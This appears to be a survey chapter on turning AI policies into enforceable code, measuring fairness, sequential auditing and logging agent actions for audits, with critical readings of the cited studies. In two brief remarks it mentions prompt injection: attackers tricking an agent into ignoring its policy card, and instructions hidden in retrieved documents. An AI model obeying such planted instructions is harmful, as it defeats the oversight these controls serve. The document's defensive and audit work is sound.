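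In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services. An ordinary program checked the drafts for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, and a language model compared them with the original wording. The translated set covered more of the policy than an earlier set by other researchers, who had coded 23 of the 88 rules by hand.

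But when Mondl and colleagues replayed the agent's ordinary tasks, the translated rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which it tried to write to a record. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. The agent may have skipped these steps every time, or the translation may be too strict. The study measured how much the rules blocked, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A hospital would need to find out before using the rules, because staff will switch them off if they can't get any work done.

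### Policy Cards for deployed agents

A policy engine usually sits outside the agent. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file that is deployed with each agent. Two agents built on the same model can therefore have different cards, which give them different authority.

A card has ten sections, including ones on the laws that apply, the actions the agent may take, what it must log and which events count as automatic failures. Each action rule allows an action, denies it or escalates it to a person. Exceptions need a named approver, a reason and a time limit. For example, a card for a medical triage assistant lets a remote clinic override a rule for 12 hours if two people approve.

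Mavračić's card for a bank's payments agent includes these rules, slightly simplified:

- Allow a payment of up to 2,000 to a known payee if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70, the bank trusts the device and there is no match with a sanctions list.
- Escalate if the risk score is 0.70 or higher, if a payment to a new payee is 1,000 or more, or if the customer's location doesn't fit.
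- Deny if the customer hasn't passed identity checks, if a sanctions list matches, or if the account shows signs of money laundering or tampering.

Rules this exact are easy to test, and checking these three on paper reveals gaps and an overlap. None covers a low-risk payment of 3,000 to a known payee, or a payment of 500 to a new payee. A payment of 100 from an unexpected location satisfies both the allow rule and the escalation rule. A bank would need a default for uncovered cases and an order of priority for overlaps.

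Mavračić provides a validator that checks, among other things, that every section is present, that dates are in order and that the company keeps logs for at least as long as the interval between reviews. None of the listed checks compares the conditions of different action rules, so a card with gaps like these could pass.

The evidence for Policy Cards is limited to worked examples from banking, medicine and defence, with no measured trial. People still have to write the cards, and Mavračić leaves automatic drafting and translation into Rego or Cedar to future work. The proposal also allows agents to read and enforce their own cards. This is weaker than a separate gate, because an attacker who tricks an agent into ignoring its instructions may also get it to ignore its card.

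### LabGuard's robot monitors

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, chose a much narrower target, safety rules for laboratory robots. One of their examples is a rule for hydrochloric acid, "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite". Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient of bleach, and the mixture gives off poisonous chlorine gas. The rule becomes six fields:

- Type: chemical incompatibility
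- Substances: hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite
- Actions: pour, transfer, mix
- Condition: the destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance
- Severity: high
- Response: block

A compiler uses the type to pick a ready-made check from a library and fills in the details. It rejects any rule that doesn't fit one of the checks. While the robot works, the finished monitor compares each proposed action with the current contents of the containers, without calling a language model.

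The researchers collected 203 rules from safety manuals, hazard statements and experts, added paraphrases to reach 812 examples, and trained a small language model on them. They tested it on rules from sources left out of the training data. It identified the actions that a rule covers fairly well, with an F1 of 0.79, but reproduced the exact condition only 23.1 percent of the time. Some of these mismatches may just be differences in notation. The monitors can also work despite many such errors, because once the model has picked the right type, substances and actions, the library supplies most of the rest.

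According to the paper's abstract, LabGuard reduced unsafe events in simulated robots from 39.5 to 23.8 percent. The robots had monitors in both cases, but the 39.5 percent figure is for monitors built by the same model without training. The drop therefore measures the benefit of better translation rather than the benefit of having monitors.

In a separate test of 70 unsafe scenarios, monitors built from the trained model's translations caught 41, while monitors built from human-labelled rules caught 54. The other 16, almost a quarter of the total, involve hazards that this set of checks doesn't include, such as reactions that produce heat, so even a perfect translator would have missed them. Of the 29 scenarios missed using the trained model's translations, 13 were therefore due to translation and 16 to the design of the form.

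All of these tests took place in simulation. A real robot may not have exact information about a container's contents, and the monitor's output depends on those contents.

### Where translations go wrong

Some errors recur whatever form the rules take. One is the dropped qualifier, where the rule keeps the main verb but loses the words that limit it. Habib and colleagues found an example in their human-written reference labels. The sentence "patients can view their upcoming appointments" had become a permission to view appointments, which would include past ones.

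A qualifier can also be translated correctly and then lost when the rules are exported. Habib and colleagues used NIST's Policy Machine, an engine that can't evaluate conditions such as "after registration closes". With the standard export, 98 of 715 permissions therefore applied at all times. A stricter export omits those permissions and lists them for the application to check.

Nested exceptions are even harder. HIPAA bans health plans from using genetic information for underwriting, but exempts issuers of long-term care policies. The regulation's definition of underwriting also excludes decisions about whether a treatment that a patient has requested is medically appropriate. The short rule "no genetic information for underwriting" omits both exceptions, so a guardrail based on it might stop a plan from approving a test that the patient needs.

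Exceptions are so common that the translation has to handle them from the start. In *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces rules inside a computer's operating system, a language-model agent translated 607 policies, and 214 of the translations needed an "unless" clause. The rule format must also be able to record exceptions. The main text of *Executable Governance for AI* describes fields for conditions and exceptions, but the schema in its appendix has neither and forbids extra fields.

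When a rule contains a cross-reference, part of it is in another text. Point (f) of Article 10(5) refers to records that a provider keeps under other EU laws, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A model given only that paragraph lacks the requirements for what those records must contain, and adding the text of the other laws may not be enough.

Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, had a language model rebuild decision models from a Dutch government website that tells people whether they need an environmental permit. The software added articles of the same law that the main article referred to, but for models that decide which legal regime applies, structural similarity to the official version was still only 0.37 when the text had nine or more cross-references, compared with 0.60 when it had at most four. Long sentences lowered the similarity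 even more.

The last common error is misstating how binding a rule is. In most legal drafting, "shall" imposes a duty, "should" recommends and "may" permits, while "may not" usually forbids. Datla and colleagues report that their pipeline can blur these distinctions, and their form has no field for them. The problem is greatest for a voluntary document such as the NIST framework, whose 117 rules look as binding as the 51 from the AI Act unless the reader checks the source field.

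Habib and colleagues record the difference between "must" and "may", but the Policy Machine receives both as permissions. It will let a nurse record an allergy, but it won't detect when a nurse who must record one never does. A company has to check such duties in a later audit.

### Checking a translation

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates policies into Datalog, a logic language, but warns that no formal guarantee covers the translation. If the translation omits a condition, the engine will enforce the incomplete rule. A team therefore needs a way to compare the rule with the original policy text.

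One way to check a generated rule is to run it on cases with known answers. Graus did this with 58 of the Dutch models and 13,080 input combinations. The generated models gave the official answer in 51 to 53 percent of cases on average, even though Graus had told the language model which inputs and outputs to use. Graus used GPT-5.1 with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so current language models would probably do better. Results varied between runs, and for a third of the 58 models, at least one of five attempts matched the official version on every case.

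The same test shows why reviewers shouldn't trust a rule just because it looks right. A generated model for wind turbine noise closely resembled the official one in structure but gave the same result in only 30 percent of cases. Another, for alarm installations, looked quite different from its official model but gave the same result in every case.

Most policies don't come with thousands of official answers. For these, Habib and colleagues offer a less demanding method called back-translation. A program turns each rule back into plain English, and a language model decides whether the original sentence states that rule. A few simple checks run alongside it, such as one that looks for a "must" or "may" that produced no duty or permission in the rule. Of the 714 sentences, the method sent 75 to a person for review, including 26 of the 31 with real errors.

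Three of the five missed errors were dropped conditions. The rules read naturally and stayed close to the original wording, so neither the model nor the simple checks flagged them. A reviewer can look for dropped conditions by listing every "if", "unless", "only" and "until" in the source and checking that each one appears in the rule.

Legal experts can also correct a language model's interpretation of a law before any code exists, so they don't have to read code. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), a language model first turned Article 6 of the GDPR, which lists the lawful grounds for using personal data, into if-then rules in ordinary language. Legal experts corrected these rules, and the model then converted the approved version into a program.

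## Turning ethical principles into measured quantities

To turn "treat people fairly" into a rule, a team has to choose a quantity to represent fairness, set a limit on it and decide how often to measure it.

Meta, the company that owns Facebook, and the US government had to make these choices to settle a lawsuit in 2022. The government had accused Meta of breaching the Fair Housing Act, because its algorithms showed housing ads to audiences that differed in sex and race from the people eligible to see them. The two sides agreed on a quantity called variance, which Meta calculates for each ad:

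variance = ½ × sum over all groups of |expected share of views − actual share of views|

A group's expected share of an ad's views depends on how many ads of any kind its eligible members saw in the previous 30 days. If men are expected to get 50 percent of the views but get 40, women get 60 instead of 50, and the variance is 10 percent.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Meta had until the end of 2023 to bring the variance by sex to 10 percent or less for 91.7 percent of its housing ads, and the variance by estimated race to 10 percent or less for 81 percent of them. Every four months, an outside reviewer recalculated the results from figures Meta supplied. The Fair Housing Act contains none of these numbers, so Meta and the Justice Department had to negotiate them.

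### Two fairness gaps and a drift statistic

Automated fairness checks often use one of two standard quantities. The demographic parity difference compares how often a model flags, approves or selects people in two groups:

demographic parity difference = |share of group A flagged − share of group B flagged|

Equalised odds compares the model's errors. It uses the true positive rate, the share of people with a condition whom the model flags, and the false positive rate, the share of people without it whom the model flags. (These rates describe the model's predictions about people, while the same terms elsewhere describe a check's verdicts about a system.) The equalised odds gap is the larger of two differences:

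equalised odds gap = max(|difference in true positive rates|, |difference in false positive rates|)

Suppose a model screens 100 men and 100 women for heart disease.

| Group | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 54 of 60 (90%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 58% |
| Women | 24 of 30 (80%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | 31% |

The demographic parity difference is 0.58 − 0.31 = 0.27. The equalised odds gap is 0.10, because the model finds 90 percent of the ill men but only 80 percent of the ill women. If it found 27 of the 30 ill women, the equalised odds gap would fall to zero, but the demographic parity difference would still be 0.24, since more of the men are ill.

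Both gaps can change after release, so teams also watch for drift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares the distribution of a variable in two periods:

KS = the largest value, over all x, of |F_then(x) − F_now(x)|

F(x) is the share of values at or below x. If 40 percent of last year's patients were 55 or younger, compared with 25 percent of this month's, and no other age shows a larger difference, the KS statistic is 0.15. It measures how much the age distribution has changed, which may or may not make the model less fair. It doesn't detect a change in how age relates to illness if the age distribution stays the same.

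### A pipeline that blocks unfair models

In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) built all three quantities into a pipeline for models that predict heart disease. Before a model goes live, the pipeline measures both fairness gaps between men and women on validation data held back from training, and blocks the model if either gap exceeds 0.05. After release, it retrains the model if the KS statistic over 30 days exceeds 0.20. The pipeline keeps these limits in a policy file and stores every audit with the model version. A fairness audit takes 41 seconds.

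The researchers worked mainly with 303 patient records from Cleveland. Their first model used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and had a large demographic parity difference. They reduced the difference by giving more weight in training to patients whose sex was rare among people with the same diagnosis. They also trained models on a second dataset of 70,000 people, which needed no reweighting.

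| Model | Records | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalised odds gap | Within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 303 | 88% | 0.31 | 0.00 | No |
| XGBoost, reweighted | 303 | 86% | 0.04 | 0.03 | Yes |
| XGBoost | 70,000 | 73.5% | 0.021 | 0.021 | Yes |
| Random forest | 70,000 | 71.2% | 0.012 | 0.027 | Yes |

This shows that a team can build such a gate cheaply with ordinary tools. The Cleveland figures are much weaker evidence that the gate makes models fairer. The validation set held a fifth of the data, about 61 patients. About two thirds of the Cleveland patients are men, so only about 20 patients in the set were women. Changing the prediction for one woman moves the demographic parity difference by about five percentage points, so a single prediction can determine whether a model passes.

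The figures are also inconsistent with each other. When the equalised odds gap is zero, the demographic parity difference equals the difference in disease rates multiplied by (true positive rate − false positive rate). The second factor can't exceed 1, so the first model's results imply that the disease rates of men and women differed by at least 31 points. With rates that far apart, a model could have gaps as small as 0.04 and 0.03 only if its true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by no more than about 0.23, which means it would barely distinguish ill patients from healthy ones. Such a model couldn't reach 86 percent accuracy on a dataset with nearly as many ill patients as healthy ones. Either the figures come from different sets of patients or at least one of them is wrong.

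The results after release are unclear too. The abstract reports a demographic parity difference of at most 0.05 in production, but the results section reports 0.07 and describes it as compliant. A difference of 0.07 would fail the deployment gate, though it is below the looser limit of 0.1 that the researchers used in their first audit. The evidence on drift comes from a 30-day simulation in which the KS statistic never passed 0.20, so the simulation didn't test whether retraining helps.

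Other evidence suggests that retraining can make fairness worse. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict deaths, readmissions and pneumonia after surgery, then measured gaps by race and sex every quarter for ten years. The gaps changed over time, both in the original models and in versions that the researchers updated whenever overall performance declined. Some updates restored fairness and others widened the gaps. A pipeline should therefore rerun its fairness gate after every automatic retraining.

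CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes the general design behind such pipelines. In its *Continuous RAI Validator* pattern (RAI stands for responsible AI), a component inside the system compares outcomes, such as the route a navigation system recommends, with the system's ethical requirements. The team configures when and how often this happens. When a result meets a condition the team set in advance, the validator sends an alert to rebuild the model, along with feedback on the version concerned. The one drawback CSIRO lists is that the pattern works poorly for risks that are hard to quantify.

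### The ethical choice inside the metric

Hossain and colleagues reweight the training data so that heart disease appears equally common in men and women. If the true rates differ, a model that flags both sexes equally often has to miss more ill people in one group or wrongly flag more healthy people in the other. A perfect model would flag the two sexes at different rates and so fail the gate.

The problem is easier to see with age. In the Cleveland data, 59.75 percent of patients above the average age have heart disease, compared with 30.43 percent of younger patients, according to *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (2021). A model that diagnosed every patient correctly would have a demographic parity difference of 0.29 between the age groups, but few doctors would call the model unfair. In hiring, by contrast,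 a company may want equal selection rates because it thinks past discrimination explains the differences in its data.

Equalised odds avoids this problem but conflicts with another reasonable demand, that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

- Calibration: of the people in each group who receive a risk score of 30 percent, 30 percent turn out to have the outcome.
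- Balance for people with the outcome: they receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for people without the outcome: they also receive the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups have the same base rate, the share of people who truly have the outcome. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so replacing the algorithm with a human panel doesn't avoid the problem.

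The theorem grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who didn't reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk label. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how both could be right:

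false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

In the data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Suppose a tool has 60 percent precision and 60 percent recall for both groups. Of 1,000 black defendants, 510 reoffend, and the tool flags 306 of them as high-risk. At 60 percent precision, it flags 510 people in total, including 204 (42 percent) of the 490 who don't reoffend. The same calculation for 1,000 white defendants gives 156 (26 percent) of 610. When precision is equal and base rates differ, the groups must differ in at least one error rate.

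One reply is to separate the score from the decision. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows in its COMPAS example that the scores can stay calibrated while the high-risk labels have equal error rates. This is useful when a tool produces both scores and labels. But Chouldechova's formula still applies to the labels, so a high-risk label will be more reliable for one group than for the other.

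The choice of metric can decide whether a system passes. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) measured models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. One model, trained for demographic parity, had a demographic parity gap of 0.004 between men and women, but a gap of 0.32 in true positive rates (the share of people earning over $50,000 whom the model correctly identified). Another had a demographic parity gap of 0.14 but a true positive rate gap of 0.02. With a limit of 0.05, the first model passes only on demographic parity and the second only on true positive rates.

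Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", so an engineer who picks a fairness metric from a software library decides an ethical question, perhaps without noticing. The policy file should record which metric the company chose, what it gave up by choosing it, and who approved the choice, just as Paul and Nandy record the source of each number in their tests.

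### False alarms from small samples

Suppose a bank approves exactly half of the applicants in each of two groups, so the true gap is zero. Each week, a program compares 500 new decisions per group and raises an alarm if the approval rates differ by more than 0.05. Chance alone will usually produce some difference, and its typical size is the standard error:

standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.032

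The limit is about 1.6 standard errors from zero, so about 11 percent of checks give a false alarm. Over 52 independent weekly checks, the bank should expect about six false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 99.8 percent. Each extra group or metric adds another chance of a false alarm. On the same assumptions, a model with no true gap, tested on 61 patients, would fail Hossain and colleagues' limit about 70 percent of the time.

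With about 1,800 decisions per group, the limit is three standard errors from zero, and a single check gives a false alarm about 0.3 percent of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks is still 13 percent. The bank doesn't have that many applicants in a week, but it could pool four weeks of decisions. That would reduce the yearly chance to about 2 percent, though a new problem could go unnoticed for up to a month.

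When the true gap is exactly at the limit, about half of the checks will raise an alarm, however large the sample. Estimates for small groups can be imprecise even in huge datasets. Davis and colleagues, for example, got imprecise estimates for women because only about 9 percent of the operations involved them.

### Tests built for repeated looks

Ordinary statistical tests assume that someone chooses the sample size in advance and checks the result once. But continuous monitoring involves checking again whenever new data arrives. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) offers a sequential test, which stays valid however often someone checks the result.

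The test works like a bet against the claim that the bank is fair. An imaginary gambler starts with $1. Before each pair of decisions, one from each group, the gambler chooses a stake, and the decisions then change the gambler's wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × (A − B))

A and B are each 1 if the bank approves the applicant from that group and 0 if it refuses. With a stake of 0.1, wealth rises by 10 percent when the bank approves only the applicant from group A, falls by 10 percent when it approves only the one from group B, and otherwise stays the same. A negative stake is a bet on group B. No strategy makes money on average if the two groups' approval rates are equal, but if they differ, the gambler can learn which group to bet on and accumulate wealth.

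The program raises an alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches $20. If the bank is fair, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5 percent. If it were higher, the gambler could stop at $20 and have more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The 5 percent limit holds however long the test runs, so the bank can check the result every week or after every decision.

To allow a gap of up to 0.05, the program subtracts 0.05 from the difference in each bet. It runs one bet for each direction and raises an alarm when either reaches $40.

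Chugg and colleagues tried the betting method on credit, census and insurance data. An ordinary test, repeated on each new batch without correction, was occasionally faster, but only when its false alarm rate was above 50 percent. A corrected version gave fewer false alarms but was slower than betting. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to auditors who choose each new test case based on earlier results.

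Sequential tests still need a lot of data when the true gap is close to the limit. If the limit is 0.05, a gap of 0.07 takes about seven times as long to detect as a gap of 0.10, by Chugg and colleagues' formula. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found the same pattern with a different sequential test that could use up to 4,000 decisions. It detected a gap of 0.17 after about 200 decisions on average. It needed about 2,300 for a gap of 0.09 and reached no verdict in a quarter of the runs. When they compared true positive rates, the test reached no verdict in 70 to 80 percent of runs with gaps of about 0.08. A fairness check therefore needs a third possible result, "not enough evidence", which the team shouldn't count as a pass.

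### Meeting the target while the service gets worse

Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. For example, the taxi company could obey its rule on waiting times by slowing service in the fastest districts, which would raise the citywide median until no district's waits were much longer than it.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for Meta's housing ads. The study ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with Meta's fairness system active for only one ad in each pair. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the system reduced the variance between actual and expected audience shares from above 10 percent to below it. But across all 36 pairs, ads with the system active reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12 percent more.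 For one product, both groups saw the ad less in four of six comparisons. The campaigns were only $20 each and the expected shares had to be estimated, but the results are still a clear warning that lower variance can come with reduced reach and higher cost.

The agreed metric can also be gamed. It counts views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. It also counts every ad equally, and Meta is allowed to leave 19 percent of ads above the limit for race. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all views. Imana and colleagues present these as loopholes but don't claim that Meta used them.

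They also tested a method that splits an ad's budget between groups. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less, so fairness did not require the losses. Meta's reviewer could have detected the losses by using a second metric, the number of people the ads reached. The taxi company can likewise set a limit on the citywide wait.

### Principles without an accepted measure

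Some principles have no standard metric, not even an imperfect one. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems from the Point of View of AI Ethics*, Kemell, Nurminen and Vakkuri examined the seven requirements in the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines. They found established metrics for accuracy, security and unfair bias, and ways to track energy use. They found no clear way to monitor fundamental rights, and few good options for monitoring a system's effects on society and democracy. They treat redress, which means giving people a remedy when a system harms them, mainly as a matter for the organisation.

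Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision, is partly measurable. A program can count appeals and reversals and measure response times, but the results are hard to interpret. Few appeals may mean that people accept the decisions or that they can't find the appeal form. Frequent reversals may reflect careless decisions or an appeals process that works well.

Dignity is harder to measure. A program can search a chatbot's replies for insults, but a polite system can still humiliate people, for example by making a benefit claimant prove the same disability every month. Human flourishing has to be judged over years of a person's life, and a company would struggle to separate its product's effect from everything else that affects people's lives. It may measure satisfaction scores or time spent in the app instead, because it already has those numbers.

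Fairness metrics are also biased towards available data. Hossain and colleagues audited only differences between men and women, and acknowledge that they left out other characteristics and combinations of them. A dashboard that shows a single green light for fairness can hide that omission from managers.

### When an imperfect metric is worth using

The case against these metrics is that they can give false assurance, hide ethical decisions inside engineering ones, and draw effort away from whatever isn't measured. Kemell and colleagues warn against reducing ethics to numbers for similar reasons.

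The best argument for binding targets comes from the same study of Meta. The company voluntarily extended its fairness system to job and credit ads, but without the binding targets that apply to housing. Imana and colleagues ran a hair-product ad labeled as a housing, job or credit ad. Without the system, 60 to 65 percent of the people who saw it were black. With the housing label, the figure was about 43 to 44 percent, close to the expected share. With the job and credit labels, it was 55 to 60 percent, and the variance stayed above the 10 percent limit for housing. The test covered only one ad, repeated with three audiences, but it suggests that the binding target made a difference.

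Publishing a formula also lets critics test it for flaws, which they can't do with a bare promise to "deliver ads fairly." Imana and colleagues could find the loopholes in the housing metric because the settlement defined it precisely, and they could recommend a specific repair, counting people instead of views.

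## Recording the evidence that checks need

Counting people instead of views works only if Meta's records distinguish one viewer from another. If the log records only the viewer's sex for each view, no later analysis can tell 100 women from one woman who saw the ad 100 times. Every check is limited in this way to what was recorded. A rule's evidence field names the facts needed to determine whether a system complied, but someone still has to make the system record them.

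### One entry in an agent's trace

Suppose the purchasing agent orders 40 chairs. A useful log entry would look roughly like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value | A rule that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:07:22 UTC | Orders to one vendor may not exceed EUR 5,000 in a week without approval |
| Actor | Purchasing agent 2 | Only purchasing agents may create orders |
| Authority | Standing permission from the procurement manager, no separate approval | A person must approve purchases above EUR 5,000 |
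| Input | Staff request 7731 and two supplier quotes | The agent must compare at least two quotes |
| Tool call and arguments | Create purchase order: vendor 907, 40 chairs, EUR 4,000 | Only approved vendors may receive orders |
| Result | Order 5520 accepted | The agent must tell staff when an order fails |
| Model version | Model and instructions, release 3.2 | Only approved releases may place orders |
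| Rule version | Purchasing rules, version 14 | Each order must follow the rules in force that day |
| Verdict | Allowed | No order may go out after a "deny" verdict |

Without the time of each order, the company couldn't check whether the agent had broken the rule against split orders. The log might contain two orders of EUR 4,000 to vendor 907, but nobody could tell whether the agent placed them an hour or a month apart.

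Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a similar record. It stores the action the model proposed separately from the action that ran, so an auditor can see whether something changed in between. It also stores a hash of each document the agent retrieved. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Investigators can use these hashes to trace a harmful action back to instructions that an attacker hid in a document.

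They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because it raises privacy concerns and because some model providers may forbid customers to log it. *AgentTrace* (2026) instead records the agent's deliberations alongside its operations and their context. Logged reasoning might help with checking rules about motives, since the entry above doesn't show whether the agent chose vendor 907 for its price or its nationality. However, the reasoning may not reflect what determined the choice.

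Fixed fields also make a log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated an incident and looked for the one entry that recorded a particular guardrail's evaluation of an action. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 entries, while a search by field returned only the right one. The researchers planted the incident themselves and compared their system with very basic logging, so the advantage over a mature commercial tool is probably smaller.

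Each entry took up 512 bytes and added about 48 microseconds to an action. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that, at that size, a million runs a day with a thousand entries each would produce about half a terabyte of records daily. These records contain mostly identifiers, labels and hashes, so the documents and messages themselves need separate storage.

A company might also edit its log after an incident. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system makes such edits detectable by including in each entry a hash of the previous one, so changing an entry breaks the link to the next. In a test of edits at ten positions, this chain alone detected nine. It missed the edit to the last entry, which had no entry after it, but an extra hash over each batch of 100 entries detected that edit.

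None of this reveals actions that were never recorded. To find those, a company has to compare the trace with records from elsewhere, such as its bank's list of payments.

### What developers log today

Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined what developers record. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for machine-learning projects that used any of 20 libraries for fairness, privacy, explainability or security. After they removed tutorials and other toy projects, 85 remained, containing 2,937 relevant logging statements. Two researchers classified a random sample of 340 statements by hand.

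About 73 percent of the statements recorded no metric and were mostly used for debugging. Another 14 percent recorded training settings, 5 percent recorded performance measures such as accuracy, and 4 percent recorded the model's learned parameters. The purpose of the rest was unclear. The sample had no category for fairness, privacy or explainability metrics, even though the researchers had picked these projects because they used tools for these purposes.

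The researchers then drew up a list of what developers should log. It includes fairness gaps between groups, each group's share of the training data, how much each input contributed to a prediction, and the strength of any mathematical privacy protection. They sent a survey to 2,735 contributors and got 22 replies. Twenty-one respondents agreed that logging for fairness is vital to audits. But when asked which metrics they consider, document or log, 20 chose performance measures such as accuracy, and nobody chose individual fairness, which measures whether a model treats similar people alike. One respondent said their logging didn't support responsible AI at all "because the top-down commitment is missing".

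The survey had a response rate of 0.8 percent, so it is weak evidence about developers in general. The code analysis is stronger evidence, but it may overstate the gap. For example, one credit-risk project calculated fairness metrics and saved them in a separate file, which an auditor could use if they knew it existed. Open-source code may also differ from what companies run in production.

Failing to record a fact is often more serious than failing to calculate a metric. If the log contains every decision and each applicant's group, a program can still calculate the gap in approval rates between groups a year later, but it can't do so if nobody recorded the group.

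### AuditMAI and later designs

One way to decide what to record is to start with the questions an auditor will ask. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. It is an early blueprint for continuous auditing, drawn from two industrial projects.

In one case, a federal agency used machine learning to extract key details from environmental permits. Operators wanted to track the system's confidence in each type of detail over time, and legal analysts wanted to know whether a particular run had succeeded. In the other, a platform pooled health data from small app companies for researchers. Auditors asked whether the system had checked patients' consent while collecting data, and which software libraries a study had used.

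Workshops with the project partners produced four requirements. The infrastructure should help auditors identify the relevant records, collect them from components with different formats, automate that collection, and let people with little technical knowledge analyse the results. The blueprint combines a library of audit questions, standards and tools with a four-step process (scope the audit, set up the collection, collect, then analyse and report) and supporting software services.

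Starting from questions keeps the log small, which saves money and protects privacy, but the log may lack facts needed to answer questions that come up later. Waltersdorfer and colleagues built only part of the design, in a prototype called AuditBox, and left a full evaluation to future work. They also acknowledge that their two cases may be unrepresentative.

Later designs specify the records in more detail. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, cover a language model's life from training data to incidents after release. They log human decisions alongside technical events, so an approval or a waiver has an owner, a reason and a scope. Their small open-source library shows that programmers can add such a log with a few lines of code, but they haven't reported a trial inside a company. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder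 works at the level of single actions.

### Record-keeping under the AI Act

Three articles of the AI Act cover the logs of high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring under Article 72, and let deployers monitor the system in use.

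The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An auditor could use these logs to count false matches. But the logs don't have to include inputs that led to no match, so an auditor with only the minimum contents couldn't count the people the system missed.

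Article 19, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, requires providers to keep the logs. Article 26 requires deployers to keep them too, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Both must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may create a risk, they must suspend its use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

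The European Union postponed all three articles in July, so they apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

Companies deciding what to log in the meantime can look to two draft standards, neither of which was finished as of June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 describes common logging capabilities and a model for the information recorded, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that it reached its final draft in spring 2026, while a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage.

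### Scattered logs, late answers and outside events

Even a company that logs diligently may hold only part of the evidence. Ojewale and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a bank that adapts another company's language model to answer questions about mortgages. Months later, a customer complains that the chatbot recommended an unsuitable product. The bank now needs to know which model version, instructions and settings were in use when the chatbot made the recommendation, and who had approved them. In many companies, this information is spread across software logs, configuration files and emails, and the model's supplier holds other records. If the bank kept its logs for only six months, some may be gone.

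The supplier may refuse to share its raw logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest the supplier could instead publish a signed reference to each relevant record and a few harmless details, such as the model version and a hash of the file. The bank could then confirm which model it had received without seeing the supplier's training data.

Other facts aren't known yet when the system acts. The equalised odds gap depends on which patients are really ill, and a hospital may not find out until weeks after the prediction. It then has to match each diagnosis to the right prediction, so both records need the same case number. A court that measures reoffending over two years has to keep its tool's predictions for at least that long.

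Some checks need outcomes that are never observed. If a bank refuses 300 of 1,000 loan applicants, it can eventually count the defaults among the 700 it accepted, but it won't learn how many of the 300 would have repaid. It could estimate this by approving a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects, though it would make some bad loans.

Teams often use substitute evidence that is available sooner. The system for environmental permits recorded users' corrections and the model's confidence. Both are useful warnings, but people correct only the mistakes they notice, and a model can report high confidence in a wrong answer.

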